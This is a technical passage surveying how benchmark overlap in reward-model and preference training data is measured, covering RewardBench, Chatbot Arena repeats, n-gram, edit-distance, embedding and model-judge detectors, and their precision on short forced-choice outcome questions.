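On average, the larger model improved but the smaller one got worse, and several of the changes are bigger than the gain on RewardBench. The smaller model's 7.1-point drop on RM-Bench looks like the effect of losing leaked items, since that benchmark reuses RewardBench's prompts, but the larger model lost less than a point there and neither model lost anything on RewardBench itself.

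Ordinary variation between training runs could explain the rise. Each figure comes from a single run, and a gain of 0.6 points would be about 18 of the 2,985 items if all counted equally. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, a step not described for the original runs. Small changes to the training method had effects of a similar size. Liu and colleagues tried seven alternative loss functions on the original data, and six gave the 27B model averages between 92.3 and 93.7, compared with 93.8 for the standard loss.

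The models likely lost so little once the overlap was gone because the training and test items shared prompts but had different responses. Llama wrote both responses in each Magpie Ultra pair, while RewardBench took its pairs from other sources. The test would therefore rarely contain a pair that a reward model had memorized in training. Noise does not explain the small loss.

A forced-choice question has the same parts as a reward-model item, arranged differently. The instruction to choose is the same in every question, the two outcomes replace the responses, and the outcome chosen by a majority of the simulated citizens is the preferred answer.

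| What recurs | Reward-model data | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Same request, two new responses | Same instruction, two new outcomes, so no item leakage |
| Prompt and one response | One response has a record from training | One leaked outcome |
| Prompt and both responses | The whole comparison has leaked | A leaked outcome pair |
| Prompt, both responses and preferred answer | Memory gives the right answer | A leaked pair with its answer |

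A leaked outcome pair corresponds to a repeated prompt with both of its responses. Whether it raises the score depends on whether the training and test labels prefer the same response. If they disagree, a model that remembers the pair will get it wrong.

The comparison is imperfect because a repeated prompt can help a reward model even when the responses are new. If a mathematics problem recurs, for example, a model may have memorized the solution in training and use it to judge the new responses. That should have made the Reasoning category the most sensitive to prompt overlap, yet both models improved there after the deletion. The retraining shows that this much prompt overlap had little effect on RewardBench scores. It does not show that leaked outcome pairs are harmless, because the search never established that any whole pair had leaked.

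*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a search that included the responses. The team built a new collection of 40 million pairs and deleted every item that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then looked for runs of 5 to 13 words across the prompt and both responses, and had a model judge examine the new matches. The judge classified none of them as real contamination. This check is much stricter, but it would miss a thorough rewording because the judge only examined items that shared at least five consecutive words with a benchmark.

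### Repeated prompts in Chatbot Arena

Overlap can also arise when people write all the prompts, because different people ask the same things. The website Chatbot Arena lets anyone enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine a widely followed ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that the site sent to models from Cohere, where several of them work, between November 2024 and April 2025. They used this raw traffic because the site removes duplicates from the data it releases.

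Removing duplicates within each month's data eliminated 20.14% of prompts on average, with a peak of 26.5% in March 2025. Randomly splitting one month of raw conversations would therefore put many of the same prompts in both parts. Repetition across months was lower. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, rising to 9% when Singh and colleagues also counted prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95.

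The rates for the whole site are probably higher, since a December prompt may have reappeared in January in a conversation with another company's models. A threshold of 0.95 is also strict and will miss looser rewordings. These figures cover only prompts. A prompt that reappears usually receives responses from a different pair of models, so the vote is on a new comparison.

Singh and colleagues then estimated how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with the same number of steps and batch size, and varied only the share of training examples from Arena conversations. The rest came from a general mixture of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code. They tested each model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from the site, and GPT-4o compared its responses with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

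| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

MMLU scores, which measure academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions, show no matching improvement, so the training did not make the model better at everything. Singh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of overfitting to the Arena.

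Repeated prompts can account for only part of the gain unless they were much more common than the monthly figures suggest. If 9% of the ArenaHard prompts had near-duplicates in the training data, and the model went from losing all of these comparisons to winning all of them, its win rate would rise by 9 points, to 32.5%. Repeated prompts could explain the full rise of 26.4 points only if more than a quarter of the ArenaHard prompts had near-duplicates in the training data. That is possible, because ArenaHard's prompts come from the same website as the training data, and the description of the experiment includes no count of the prompts found in both.

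Much of the rise may instead come from the similarity between Arena conversations and ArenaHard. Both contain the same kinds of requests, so a model can learn to handle them without having seen any specific ArenaHard prompt. Another training run that excludes the ArenaHard prompts and their near-duplicates would separate the two effects. A second useful run would replace the Arena data with the same amount of chat data from elsewhere, since the model without Arena data may have had too little training on open-ended conversation.

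The same ambiguity affects preference edits. A model may do well on new outcomes because they resemble ones it was trained on, and in that case deleting duplicates would not lower its score.

### Audits of DPO data

Developers can also train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) checked the DPO data of Tulu 3, an openly documented training recipe, against 17 benchmarks. Nine showed no overlap. The highest rates were 2.72% for PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 1.24% for AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The paper advertises a model with "verifiably no contamination", a stronger claim than its figures support. It also lists the percentages without stating what counted as a match, so it is hard to tell which kinds of overlap the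 zeros rule out.

The choice of matching rule can greatly change the measured overlap. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) applies four rules to the Tulu 3 supervised fine-tuning data, which is used before preference training. The proportion of AlpacaEval prompts with a match was 0.87% for identical text, 2.61% for n-gram overlap, 40.67% for embedding similarity, and 8.9% when a language model also assessed the matches. Alrashed's figure for the same data and benchmark is 1.37%. If the language model's assessment is roughly right, a search for shared words would miss most of the overlapping prompts. The DPO data, whose measured overlap is 1.24%, could have a similar share of undetected reworded prompts, but these figures do not establish that.

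Overlap also spreads when developers combine datasets. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares five open DPO datasets, chosen because they appear often in research. Two of them, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, are also among the eight sources of Preference 700K. Any benchmark prompts in those two can therefore end up in the training data of both reward models and models trained with DPO, and removing them from one collection leaves the copies in the others.

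### Benchmarks with new prompts

The makers of a benchmark can look for prompts that no training set is likely to contain, instead of cleaning the training data. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) took about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations in WildChat, a project that collects people's chatbot conversations with their consent. They also compared the prompts with twenty common tests of language models and made sure that none overlapped. This comparison protects only against overlap with other tests. Protection against overlap with training data comes from using unpublished conversations, so it doesn't extend to the safety prompts, which build on an existing dataset.

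Of the nine reward-model tests that Malik and colleagues compared, only RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of a benchmark called PPE use prompts that are both human-written and unseen. The PPE prompts come from Chatbot Arena, where Singh and colleagues found that a fair number of prompts recur month after month. A model trained on other Arena conversations may therefore have already seen some of the PPE prompts.

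Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. The new test is harder by design, so leakage can't account for the whole gap. Most items have four responses instead of two, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. A better clue is that the two benchmarks agree less closely about other developers' models than about the ones Malik and colleagues trained themselves. Malik and colleagues suggest that developers may have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. This could happen without any items shared between the training and evaluation data, if developers kept trying methods and selected whatever scored best.

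New prompts also lose their novelty once the benchmark is public. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 items from RewardBench 2 to develop written instructions for model judges, and tests the judges on the other 1,263 items, excluding one category. The two sets contain different items, but they come from the same sources and were built the same way. A good result therefore shows that the instructions work for items of this kind, but not that they would work on a new benchmark.

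Developers of training data have begun to combine several kinds of search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a procedure that first removes standard text shared by a whole dataset, then compares prompts by both word sequences and embeddings. For each benchmark question, it selects the 20 closest training items overall and the top two on each measure. A model judge then examines the selected items that pass a similarity threshold. This can catch reworded prompts, but it does not compare responses.

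This procedure would need some changes for preference edits. Removing the standard text is essential, because every forced-choice question contains the same instruction and would otherwise match every other question. A limit of about 24 candidates per test item would be too low, since an average outcome in the utility-control experiment appears in about 55 training questions. Comparing the outcomes themselves would be simpler. With 75 outcomes reserved for testing and 298 used in training, there are 22,350 combinations, few enough for a model judge to examine every one.

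## Detectors that compare words

Most searches for overlap compare the wording of training and test texts, as the RewardBench script does. Such comparisons take little computing power, so developers can run them on an entire training corpus. But the usual settings suit long documents, while a forced-choice question consists of two very short texts inside a fixed instruction.

### N-grams and substrings

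An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. A typical program converts a text to lower case, deletes the punctuation and lists every n-gram. A text of $m$ words has $m-n+1$ of them, or none if $m$ is smaller than $n$. "You receive a kayak." has three 2-grams ("you receive", "receive a" and "a kayak") and one 4-gram.

The simplest rule declares a match if any n-gram in the test item also occurs in the training data. An alternative is to measure containment, the share of the test item's n-grams that occur there. If $G_n(t)$ is the set of n-grams in test item $t$ and $G_n(d)$ is the set in training text $d$, containment is

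$$C(t,d)=\frac{|G_n(t)\cap G_n(d)|}{|G_n(t)|}$$

*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for internet-scale text, computes this share with 50-character substrings instead of n-grams. It labels an item clean if the share is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

The simpler rule can flag an item when only its accompanying text matches the training data. *GLaM* (2021) uses that rule and counts 3,013 of 3,270 questions in the BoolQ benchmark as overlapping with training data, but only 6 of 1,767 in Winogrande. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage from Wikipedia, while Winogrande items are a sentence or two long. Much of the difference probably comes from copies of the passages, which are weak evidence that the questions leaked.

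*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's report on GPT-3, describes two uses of n-grams. Before training, the researchers searched the training data for 13-grams that also occurred in a test, and deleted each one along with a 200-character window around it. Later, they used n-grams to sort the test items into clean and dirty ones. For each dataset, they set $n$ to a length that about 95% of the items reach, with a minimum of 8 words for natural text and a maximum of 13.

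OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares characters instead of words. The researchers deleted spaces and symbols from the texts and drew three random 50-character substrings from each test item. They counted the item as contaminated if any of the three occurred in a training text. If an item had fewer than 50 characters, they searched for the whole item. For the exams, they also computed a score without the questions that appeared in GPT-4's training data, and published the lower of the two scores.

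### Applying the rules to forced-choice questions

In the format of Mazeika and colleagues, every question opens with the same 21-word instruction, so all training and test questions share its nine 13-grams. A 13-gram rule applied to whole prompts therefore flags the entire test set, and deleting 200 characters around each match would remove most of every training question. The 50-character rule also fails whenever one of its random substrings falls inside the instruction.

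*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a scoring rule called Longest-Match, which counts only the longest matching run of words in an item, so scattered common phrases don't add up to a high score. In a forced-choice question, the longest matching run would often be the instruction itself, so unrelated questions with the same instruction could still score high.

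Removing the instruction causes the opposite problem. "You receive a kayak." has only four words, too few for an 8-gram or a 13-gram, so neither of the GPT-3 searches could find it. The two options together may be long enough. "Option A: You receive a kayak. Option B: You spend 2 hours sorting old photographs." has 15 words and three 13-grams. A 13-gram rule would find this pair if it recurred in the same order, but not if the options were swapped. It would also miss the kayak option in most other pairs.

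The GPT-4 rule works better on short items because it searches for them whole. It reduces the kayak outcome to "Youreceiveakayak" and finds every exact copy. But it also reduces "You receive $10." to "Youreceive10", which occurs inside "Youreceive10000". If the training set contained "You receive $10,000." but not "You receive $10.", the rule would still report a leak.

Shorter n-grams produce more chance matches. *Latxa* (2024), a report on a language model for Basque, notes that runs of one to five words are more likely to overlap with training data because they tend to be common combinations. The number of matches can change greatly with $n$. *TinyGSM* (2023) compares 11.0 million synthetic mathematics questions with the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. It finds that 22 of the questions share a 13-gram with the test set, while about 38,000 share an 8-gram.

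### What to remove before comparing

Researchers can avoid several of these failures by reducing each question to its two outcomes before they search. The order of the steps matters:

1. Remove the template, meaning the opening instruction and the closing request for an A or a B.
2. Replace the letter of the training answer with the outcome it refers to, then remove the option labels.
3. Sort the two outcomes alphabetically, so that both orders of a pair become the same text.

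A program that sorts the options before removing their labels always puts the text that begins with "Option A" first, so the two orders of a pair still differ.

A detector can also lowercase the text and remove punctuation, but it should keep numbers. *TinyGSM* removes numbers, which makes sense for mathematics because changing the numbers in a problem leaves it much the same. In a list of outcomes, removing numbers as well would reduce both "You receive $10." and "You receive $500,000." to "you receive".

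After this preparation, searching for identical text finds all item leakage, both of single outcomes and of whole pairs. Finding paraphrase leakage requires a score for partial matches.

### Similarity scores

Jaccard similarity divides the number of n-grams that two texts share by the number that occur in either of them:

$$J(t,d)=\frac{|G_n(t)\cap G_n(d)|}{|G_n(t)\cup G_n(d)|}$$

Unlike containment, Jaccard similarity penalizes differences in length. If a text with 40 different words includes all four words of the kayak outcome, the containment of single words is 1 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.1. Jaccard similarity is therefore better for comparing two outcomes than for finding an outcome inside a long document.

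MinHash quickly estimates Jaccard similarity between texts in a large collection. A hash function assigns every n-gram a fixed but effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. Each n-gram in the two texts is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum only if they share that n-gram, so the probability of a match equals $J$. With 128 different hash functions, the share of matches estimates $J$ with a standard error of at most 0.044. A few hundred outcomes can be compared directly without MinHash, which would miss the same rewordings as Jaccard similarity.

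Edit similarity compares characters instead of n-grams. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds open training data for reasoning models, use a version called Indel similarity, after "insertion" and "deletion":

$$\text{Indel}(s_1,s_2)=100\times\frac{\text{LCS}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of characters in the text $s$, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Guha and colleagues treat a score of 75% as a sign of contamination.

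The table below applies these measures to one reworded outcome and two pairs of different outcomes. For containment, the second outcome in each row is the test item.

| Outcomes compared | Same meaning | Containment, single words | Jaccard, single words | Jaccard, 2-grams | Indel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You receive a kayak." and "Someone gives you a kayak." | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 58% |
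| "You receive $10." and "You receive $500,000." | No | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 71% |
| "You receive a kayak." and "You receive a horse." | No | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 75% |

No threshold on any of these measures sorts all three rows correctly. The reworded kayak never scores higher than the two sums of money and always scores lower than the kayak and the horse, so any threshold low enough to catch the rewording also merges different outcomes. The 75% threshold misses the rewording, but the kayak and the horse score exactly 75%. "You receive $10." and "You receive $100." score 94%.

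The scores go wrong because most of the words that outcomes share come from the template. One remedy is to ignore common phrases. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) did this when checking the English source documents of a translated training corpus, counting a matching n-gram only if it occurred fewer than 10 times in the corpus. For forced-choice questions, this rule would discard the matches that matter, because outcomes typically recur in dozens of training questions. It would work better to count how often a phrase occurs in the list of distinct outcomes, where "you receive" is common and "kayak" is rare.

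Another remedy is to require a match on something specific. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed a training prompt only if it matched a test prompt exactly, or if the two shared both an n-gram and a "substantive anchor" such as the same title or named entity. This removed 27 of 12,999 prompts. In outcome data, the anchor could be the object received, which would link the two kayak wordings and separate the kayak from the horse. But "You lose a kayak." and "You receive a kayak." share a phrase and an anchor despite having opposite meanings. A rewording of the second sentence that called the kayak a small paddle boat would also lose the shared anchor.

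### Measured performance

Guha and colleagues tested their detector on 3,092 contaminated items and 3,000 clean ones. They made the contaminated items from questions in three benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Some were exact copies. In others, they embedded the question in a longer text, replaced several words, numbers and variable names with equivalents, or changed the punctuation, sentence order and paragraph breaks. The clean items were original questions they wrote. The detector flags an item if its Indel similarity to a test question reaches 75%, or if the two share 13 consecutive tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. It missed 12 of the contaminated items and flagged 1.4% of the clean ones. Because the researchers tuned the detector on the same items, it may do worse on others.

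*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result on duplicates from real training data. The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for semantic duplicates of problems from two programming benchmarks, CodeForces (competition problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises). They found the duplicates with embeddings and a model judge, then applied published decontamination methods to the confirmed pairs.

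| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 50-character substrings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3, 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3, full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (Jaccard of at least 0.8) with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Detector for copied code | Not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings | Not run | 0.20% |
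| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

Both studies tested 13-gram rules, so the gap comes mainly from what each counted as contamination. The *OpenThoughts* researchers made their contaminated items by editing the original text, so the items keep most of it. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By their classification, 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of the MBPP pairs use the same algorithm for a differently stated problem. Such pairs may share hardly any wording. The Olmo team had also decontaminated its data before the search, which may have removed some of the easiest matches.

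The 10.87% figure is therefore too pessimistic a guide to how well the methods catch paraphrases. Near-verbatim restatements and same-language paraphrases make up only 25.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 21.5% of the MBPP sample. The methods caught at most 43% of these in CodeForces and about 3% in MBPP, which would require every pair they removed to be of this kind. Length probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere." is a complete MBPP instruction, and at 10 words it is too short to contain a 13-gram unless the search includes the accompanying code. Most of the example outcomes here are even shorter.

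Allowing inexact matches helps somewhat. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) compares runs of 10 tokens and accepts similar runs as well as identical ones. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 benchmark items, and the softer search flagged 36 more. The softer search can find a sentence with a few changed words, but not a short outcome that has been fully reworded, because no run of 10 tokens is left to compare.

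Developers nevertheless rely mostly on matching words or characters. Spiesberger and colleagues list the methods disclosed for nine model releases:

| Model release | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, Qwen, Qwen 2.5-Math | 13-grams |
| Olmo 3 | 13-grams, with further steps only for texts that match |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10-grams |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact matches, substrings and 20-grams |
| GPT-4 | Substrings |
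| Llama 3 | Exact matches |
| Gemini 2.5 | n-grams and an unspecified comparison of meaning |

Word matching also produces false alarms. Manual inspection found that 23% of the items flagged in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* search were false alarms, while the *OpenThoughts* detector wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean items. These rates are not comparable because the first is a share of flagged items and the second is a share of clean ones. When leaks are rare, a small share of the clean items can outnumber all the real leaks. If 10,000 of a million training questions had leaked and the *OpenThoughts* detector performed as well as it did in its own test, it would find about 9,960 of the leaks but also flag 13,860 clean questions, so 58% of its flags would be false.

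## Detectors that compare meaning

Comparing words does not reliably distinguish a reworded outcome from a different one. Researchers looking for paraphrase leakage therefore compare meanings, using either embeddings, which give a similarity score for any two texts, or a model judge, which classifies whether two texts mean the same thing. Embeddings require little enough computation for millions of comparisons, but someone has to choose the score that counts as a match. A model judge avoids that choice but requires a language model call for every comparison.

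### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the two lengths makes the cosine depend only on the vectors' directions. In an invented example with two numbers per text, "You receive a kayak." has the vector (3, 4), "Someone gives you a kayak." has (4, 3), and the outcome about sorting photographs has (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The two kayak outcomes have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and the first kayak outcome and the photograph outcome have a cosine of 0.

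Detectors that compare meaning can match texts that share no words, which is their main advantage over n-gram detectors. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared benchmark items with rewordings they had generated, cosine similarity usually separated the duplicates better than Jaccard similarity or overlap in runs of two or three words.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers have chosen thresholds in very different ways. In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained programs, mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, to decide whether a user's prompt needs an expensive language model or can go to a cheap one. Before testing on public benchmarks, they compared every test prompt with all the training prompts and discarded the test prompts that had a match at a threshold of 0.95. They give no reason for that figure, which Singh and colleagues also used when they counted repeated Arena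 prompts.

In the same paper, the closest training prompt to a benchmark prompt had an average similarity of 0.48 to 0.65, depending on the benchmark and the training data. A reworded prompt that scored 0.85 would be well above those averages, but it would stay in the test because it falls below the 0.95 cutoff.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, chose their similarity threshold by reading pairs of questions. They trained models to predict how groups of Americans answer survey questions, using 3,229 questions for training and, as one of their tests, about 500 others from the same survey programme. Of the roughly 1.6 million pairs between the two sets, they read those with similarity from 0.8 to 1.0 and found that a threshold of 0.87 caught every pair with the same meaning. They preferred a few false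 matches to a missed one. Inspection is a better basis for a threshold than picking a round number, although theirs would have missed any pair with the same meaning that scored below 0.8.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how the share of true duplicates changes with similarity. A model judge labeled 128,408 pairs, each containing a programming problem and one of the training texts closest to it. Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8, so 15–40% of the matches in that highest range were still false. The researchers suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical threshold. A threshold of 0.87 or 0.95 would have missed the duplicates at lower similarities.

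Whether a threshold of 0.95 is strict or 0.5 is lenient depends on the embedding model, because models spread their scores differently, and each of these studies used a different one. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, needed a threshold of 0.9 for one embedding model and 0.6 for another on the same programming problems.

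A single model may also need different thresholds for different subjects. Yang and colleagues plotted the similarities among questions in several subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. A threshold of 0.8 would work for abstract algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions. Lowering it to 0.4 would produce many false matches in algebra, where different questions look alike.

Lists of outcomes probably resemble algebra in this respect, because they consist of short sentences built on a few templates, so a threshold borrowed from surveys or programming problems would be arbitrary. Researchers would do better to read a sample of their own pairs, as Suh and colleagues did, including some from well below the range where they expect matches.

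### Numbers, negations and named parties

Outcomes often differ in a single detail that determines their value, such as a sum of money, a verb ("receive" or "lose") or the name of the party that wins an election. Cosine similarity combines topic, wording and detail in one score, so two different outcomes with the same topic and template could score very high, while an outcome and its rewording in a new template could score lower.

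Mathematics tests contain similar cases. Yang and colleagues found a test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother that matched a training question about Diane except for the names and numbers. They leave open whether such a pair should count as contamination, since a model could learn the solution method from one and apply it to the other. There is less doubt when the items describe outcomes, because changing a sum of money changes the outcome.

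Opposites are a more serious problem. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training problem as a duplicate if it is the logical complement of the test problem. A model that can solve one can easily solve the other by reversing the program's final condition. These complements make up 1.6% of their CodeForces duplicates and 4.1% of the MBPP sample. Under the same definition, "You lose a kayak." could count as a duplicate of "You receive a kayak.", even though the preferred answer would usually be reversed. A judge or classifier built for programming problems therefore needs new instructions before anyone uses it on outcomes.

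Researchers can test whether their embedding model distinguishes rewordings from changes in meaning. They could take 50 outcomes and write four variants of each: a rewording, a version with a different number, a negated version and a version with a different person or party. If every rewording scores as more similar to its original than every altered version does, a threshold between the two groups will work. If the groups overlap, no threshold can separate them, and the embeddings are useful only for finding candidates for a judge or a person to examine.

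### The LLM decontaminator

Yang and colleagues' LLM decontaminator combines embeddings with a judge. For each test item, it first retrieves the $k$ training items with the highest cosine similarity. It then gives GPT-4 the test item with each retrieved item in turn, and GPT-4 outputs "True" if the training item might be a rewording and "False" if not. The first step only ranks the candidates, so it needs no threshold, and each test item takes $k$ calls to GPT-4 regardless of the size of the training set.

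In the audit of Tulu 3 data described earlier, the second step, a language model's assessment, removed most of the matches that embeddings had flagged.

Yang and colleagues compared detectors on pairs of questions from three MMLU subjects, with 200 pairs for each test. Half the pairs matched a question with its rewording, and the other half were random. The researchers tested English rewordings and Chinese translations separately. The table shows F1 scores, on which random guessing gets 0.5. The threshold for both embedding models was 0.5.

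| Detector | Algebra, English | Sociology, English | US history, English | Algebra, Chinese | Sociology, Chinese | US history, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, search model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0.179 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939 | 1 | 0.985 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.950 | 0.980 |

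The n-gram scores of zero are largely a result of the researchers' rewording procedure, which rejects versions that a check such as n-gram overlap would catch, so the other rows are more informative. On English algebra and sociology questions, the search model's embeddings slightly outperformed the judge. The judge raised no false alarms, so its English scores imply that it missed between 6 and 11 of every 100 rewordings. But it was more consistent than the embedding models. It never scored below 0.94, while each of them failed badly on at least one test.

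The results were similar for programming problems. When the researchers rewrote Python solutions from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in different Python code, the two embedding models scored 0.903 and 0.938 and the judge scored 0.995. When they translated the solutions into C, the embedding models' scores fell to 0.438 and 0.774, while the judge scored 0.974.

These scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work on outcomes, because the pairs that were not rewordings were random. Two random sociology questions usually differ in almost everything, so a detector can reject them without comparing details. The test contains no deliberate near-misses like the kayak and the horse, or $10 and $500,000. But the embedding models and GPT-4 are several generations old, so a current judge may well miss fewer rewordings.

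In practice, the retrieval step also limits what the judge can find, because the judge never receives a reworded item that the embedding model ranks below the top $k$. Yang and colleagues set $k$ to 1 in some of their audits of public training data. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that this is too low for hard cases. Only 28.4% of CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had one among the 100 closest matches in each training dataset.

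Even so, the audits found overlap. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by a language model, contained rewordings of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems. The training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, contained rewordings of 79 of the 5,000 problems in its test set. One test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to find how many positive three-digit numbers are divisible by 11.

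The MATH case is the closest to a preference edit, since the training and test sets come from one collection and nobody copied the test. But the count of 79 is uncertain, because the judge made at least 5,000 comparisons, and a false-alarm rate of just 1% would account for about 50 of the 79. The judge made no errors on 100 random pairs per test, but that sample is too small to rule out a 1% rate. The same rate would produce only about two false alarms among the 164 HumanEval problems, so the CodeAlpaca result is much more reliable.

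### Checking the judge

A judge's answers need checking against human ones. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The table shows how often the judge called a pair a duplicate.

| Human label | Relation of training task to test task | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or equivalent | The same task | 100% | At least 96.5% |
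| Subset | Includes the test task and more | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Superset | Covers only part of the test task | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | Shares a technique | 0% | Not used |
| Unrelated | Different task | 0% | 4.5% |

The researchers count the top two rows as duplicates and the rest as non-duplicates. The judge detected almost all restatements of the same task, the category most like a reworded outcome. Most of the duplicates it missed were training tasks that went beyond the test task.

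The false-alarm rates are based on few pairs. In the MBPP rows, apart from the exact matches, the judge assessed 20 pairs ten times each. The 4.5% for unrelated pairs is therefore nine wrong answers out of 200, and one or two difficult pairs could have caused all of them. Even if a judge makes no errors on $n$ different pairs, its true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 non-matching pairs without an error.

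Asking the same judge again adds little, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes. Its labels agreed closely over ten runs, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78 on CodeForces and 0.90 on MBPP, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used a judge on questions much closer to preference data. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave the transcripts to a language model, and had it predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. If an interviewer had asked one of the survey questions in other words, the model could have copied the answer.

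Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairings of a survey question with an interview question. A GPT-4.1 classifier flagged possible duplicates, and people reviewed every flag. The researchers removed 27 of the 177 survey questions with fixed answer options, or 15%. An independent coder also labelled a sample of 500 pairings to look for duplicates the classifier had missed. Because the classifier examined every pairing, the researchers did not need embeddings to find candidates. Comparing every pair of the 373 outcomes in the utility-control experiment would take 69,378 comparisons, only about a quarter more than Park and colleagues made.

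They also used the procedure to compare the survey questions with each other, and it found no synonyms. Two of the questions ask whether sex before marriage is wrong, one in general and one for people aged 14 to 16. These questions have the same answer options and differ only in the age condition. The procedure correctly kept them apart, whereas a similarity threshold might have merged them.

With synonymous questions removed, the interviews still stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining survey questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten, according to another model's labels for 200 participants. Training outcomes can reveal information in the same way. "You receive a kayak and a paddle." is not a rewording of "You receive a kayak.", but a model trained on the longer outcome has learned something about the shorter one. Spiesberger and colleagues'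 judge would probably put such a pair in the subset category and count it as a duplicate. Researchers checking a preference edit should give these pairs their own label, so they can decide later how strict to make the test.

### When true matches are rare

As with word matching, most flags can be false when true matches are rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of comparisons that are true matches, $r$ the judge's recall (the share of true matches that it flags) and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are right, known as precision, is

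$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose 1% of the 69,378 outcome comparisons are true matches, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5.5% false-alarm rate, the worst in the table above.

| | Comparisons | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in other words | 694 | 624 |
| Different outcomes | 68,684 | 3,778 |
| Total | 69,378 | 4,402 |

Only 14% of the flags are correct. The 1% share of true matches is also a high estimate, because it would mean the average outcome had between three and four rewordings on the list. If each outcome had just one, true matches would make up 0.27% of comparisons and precision would be about 4%.

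The false-alarm rate could be lower in practice, because most comparisons would involve outcomes with nothing in common, such as a kayak and a carbon tax, which a good judge should rarely confuse. At a rate of 0.5%, the precision would be 65%. But researchers have to measure the rate on their own outcomes, since it matters far more here than recall.

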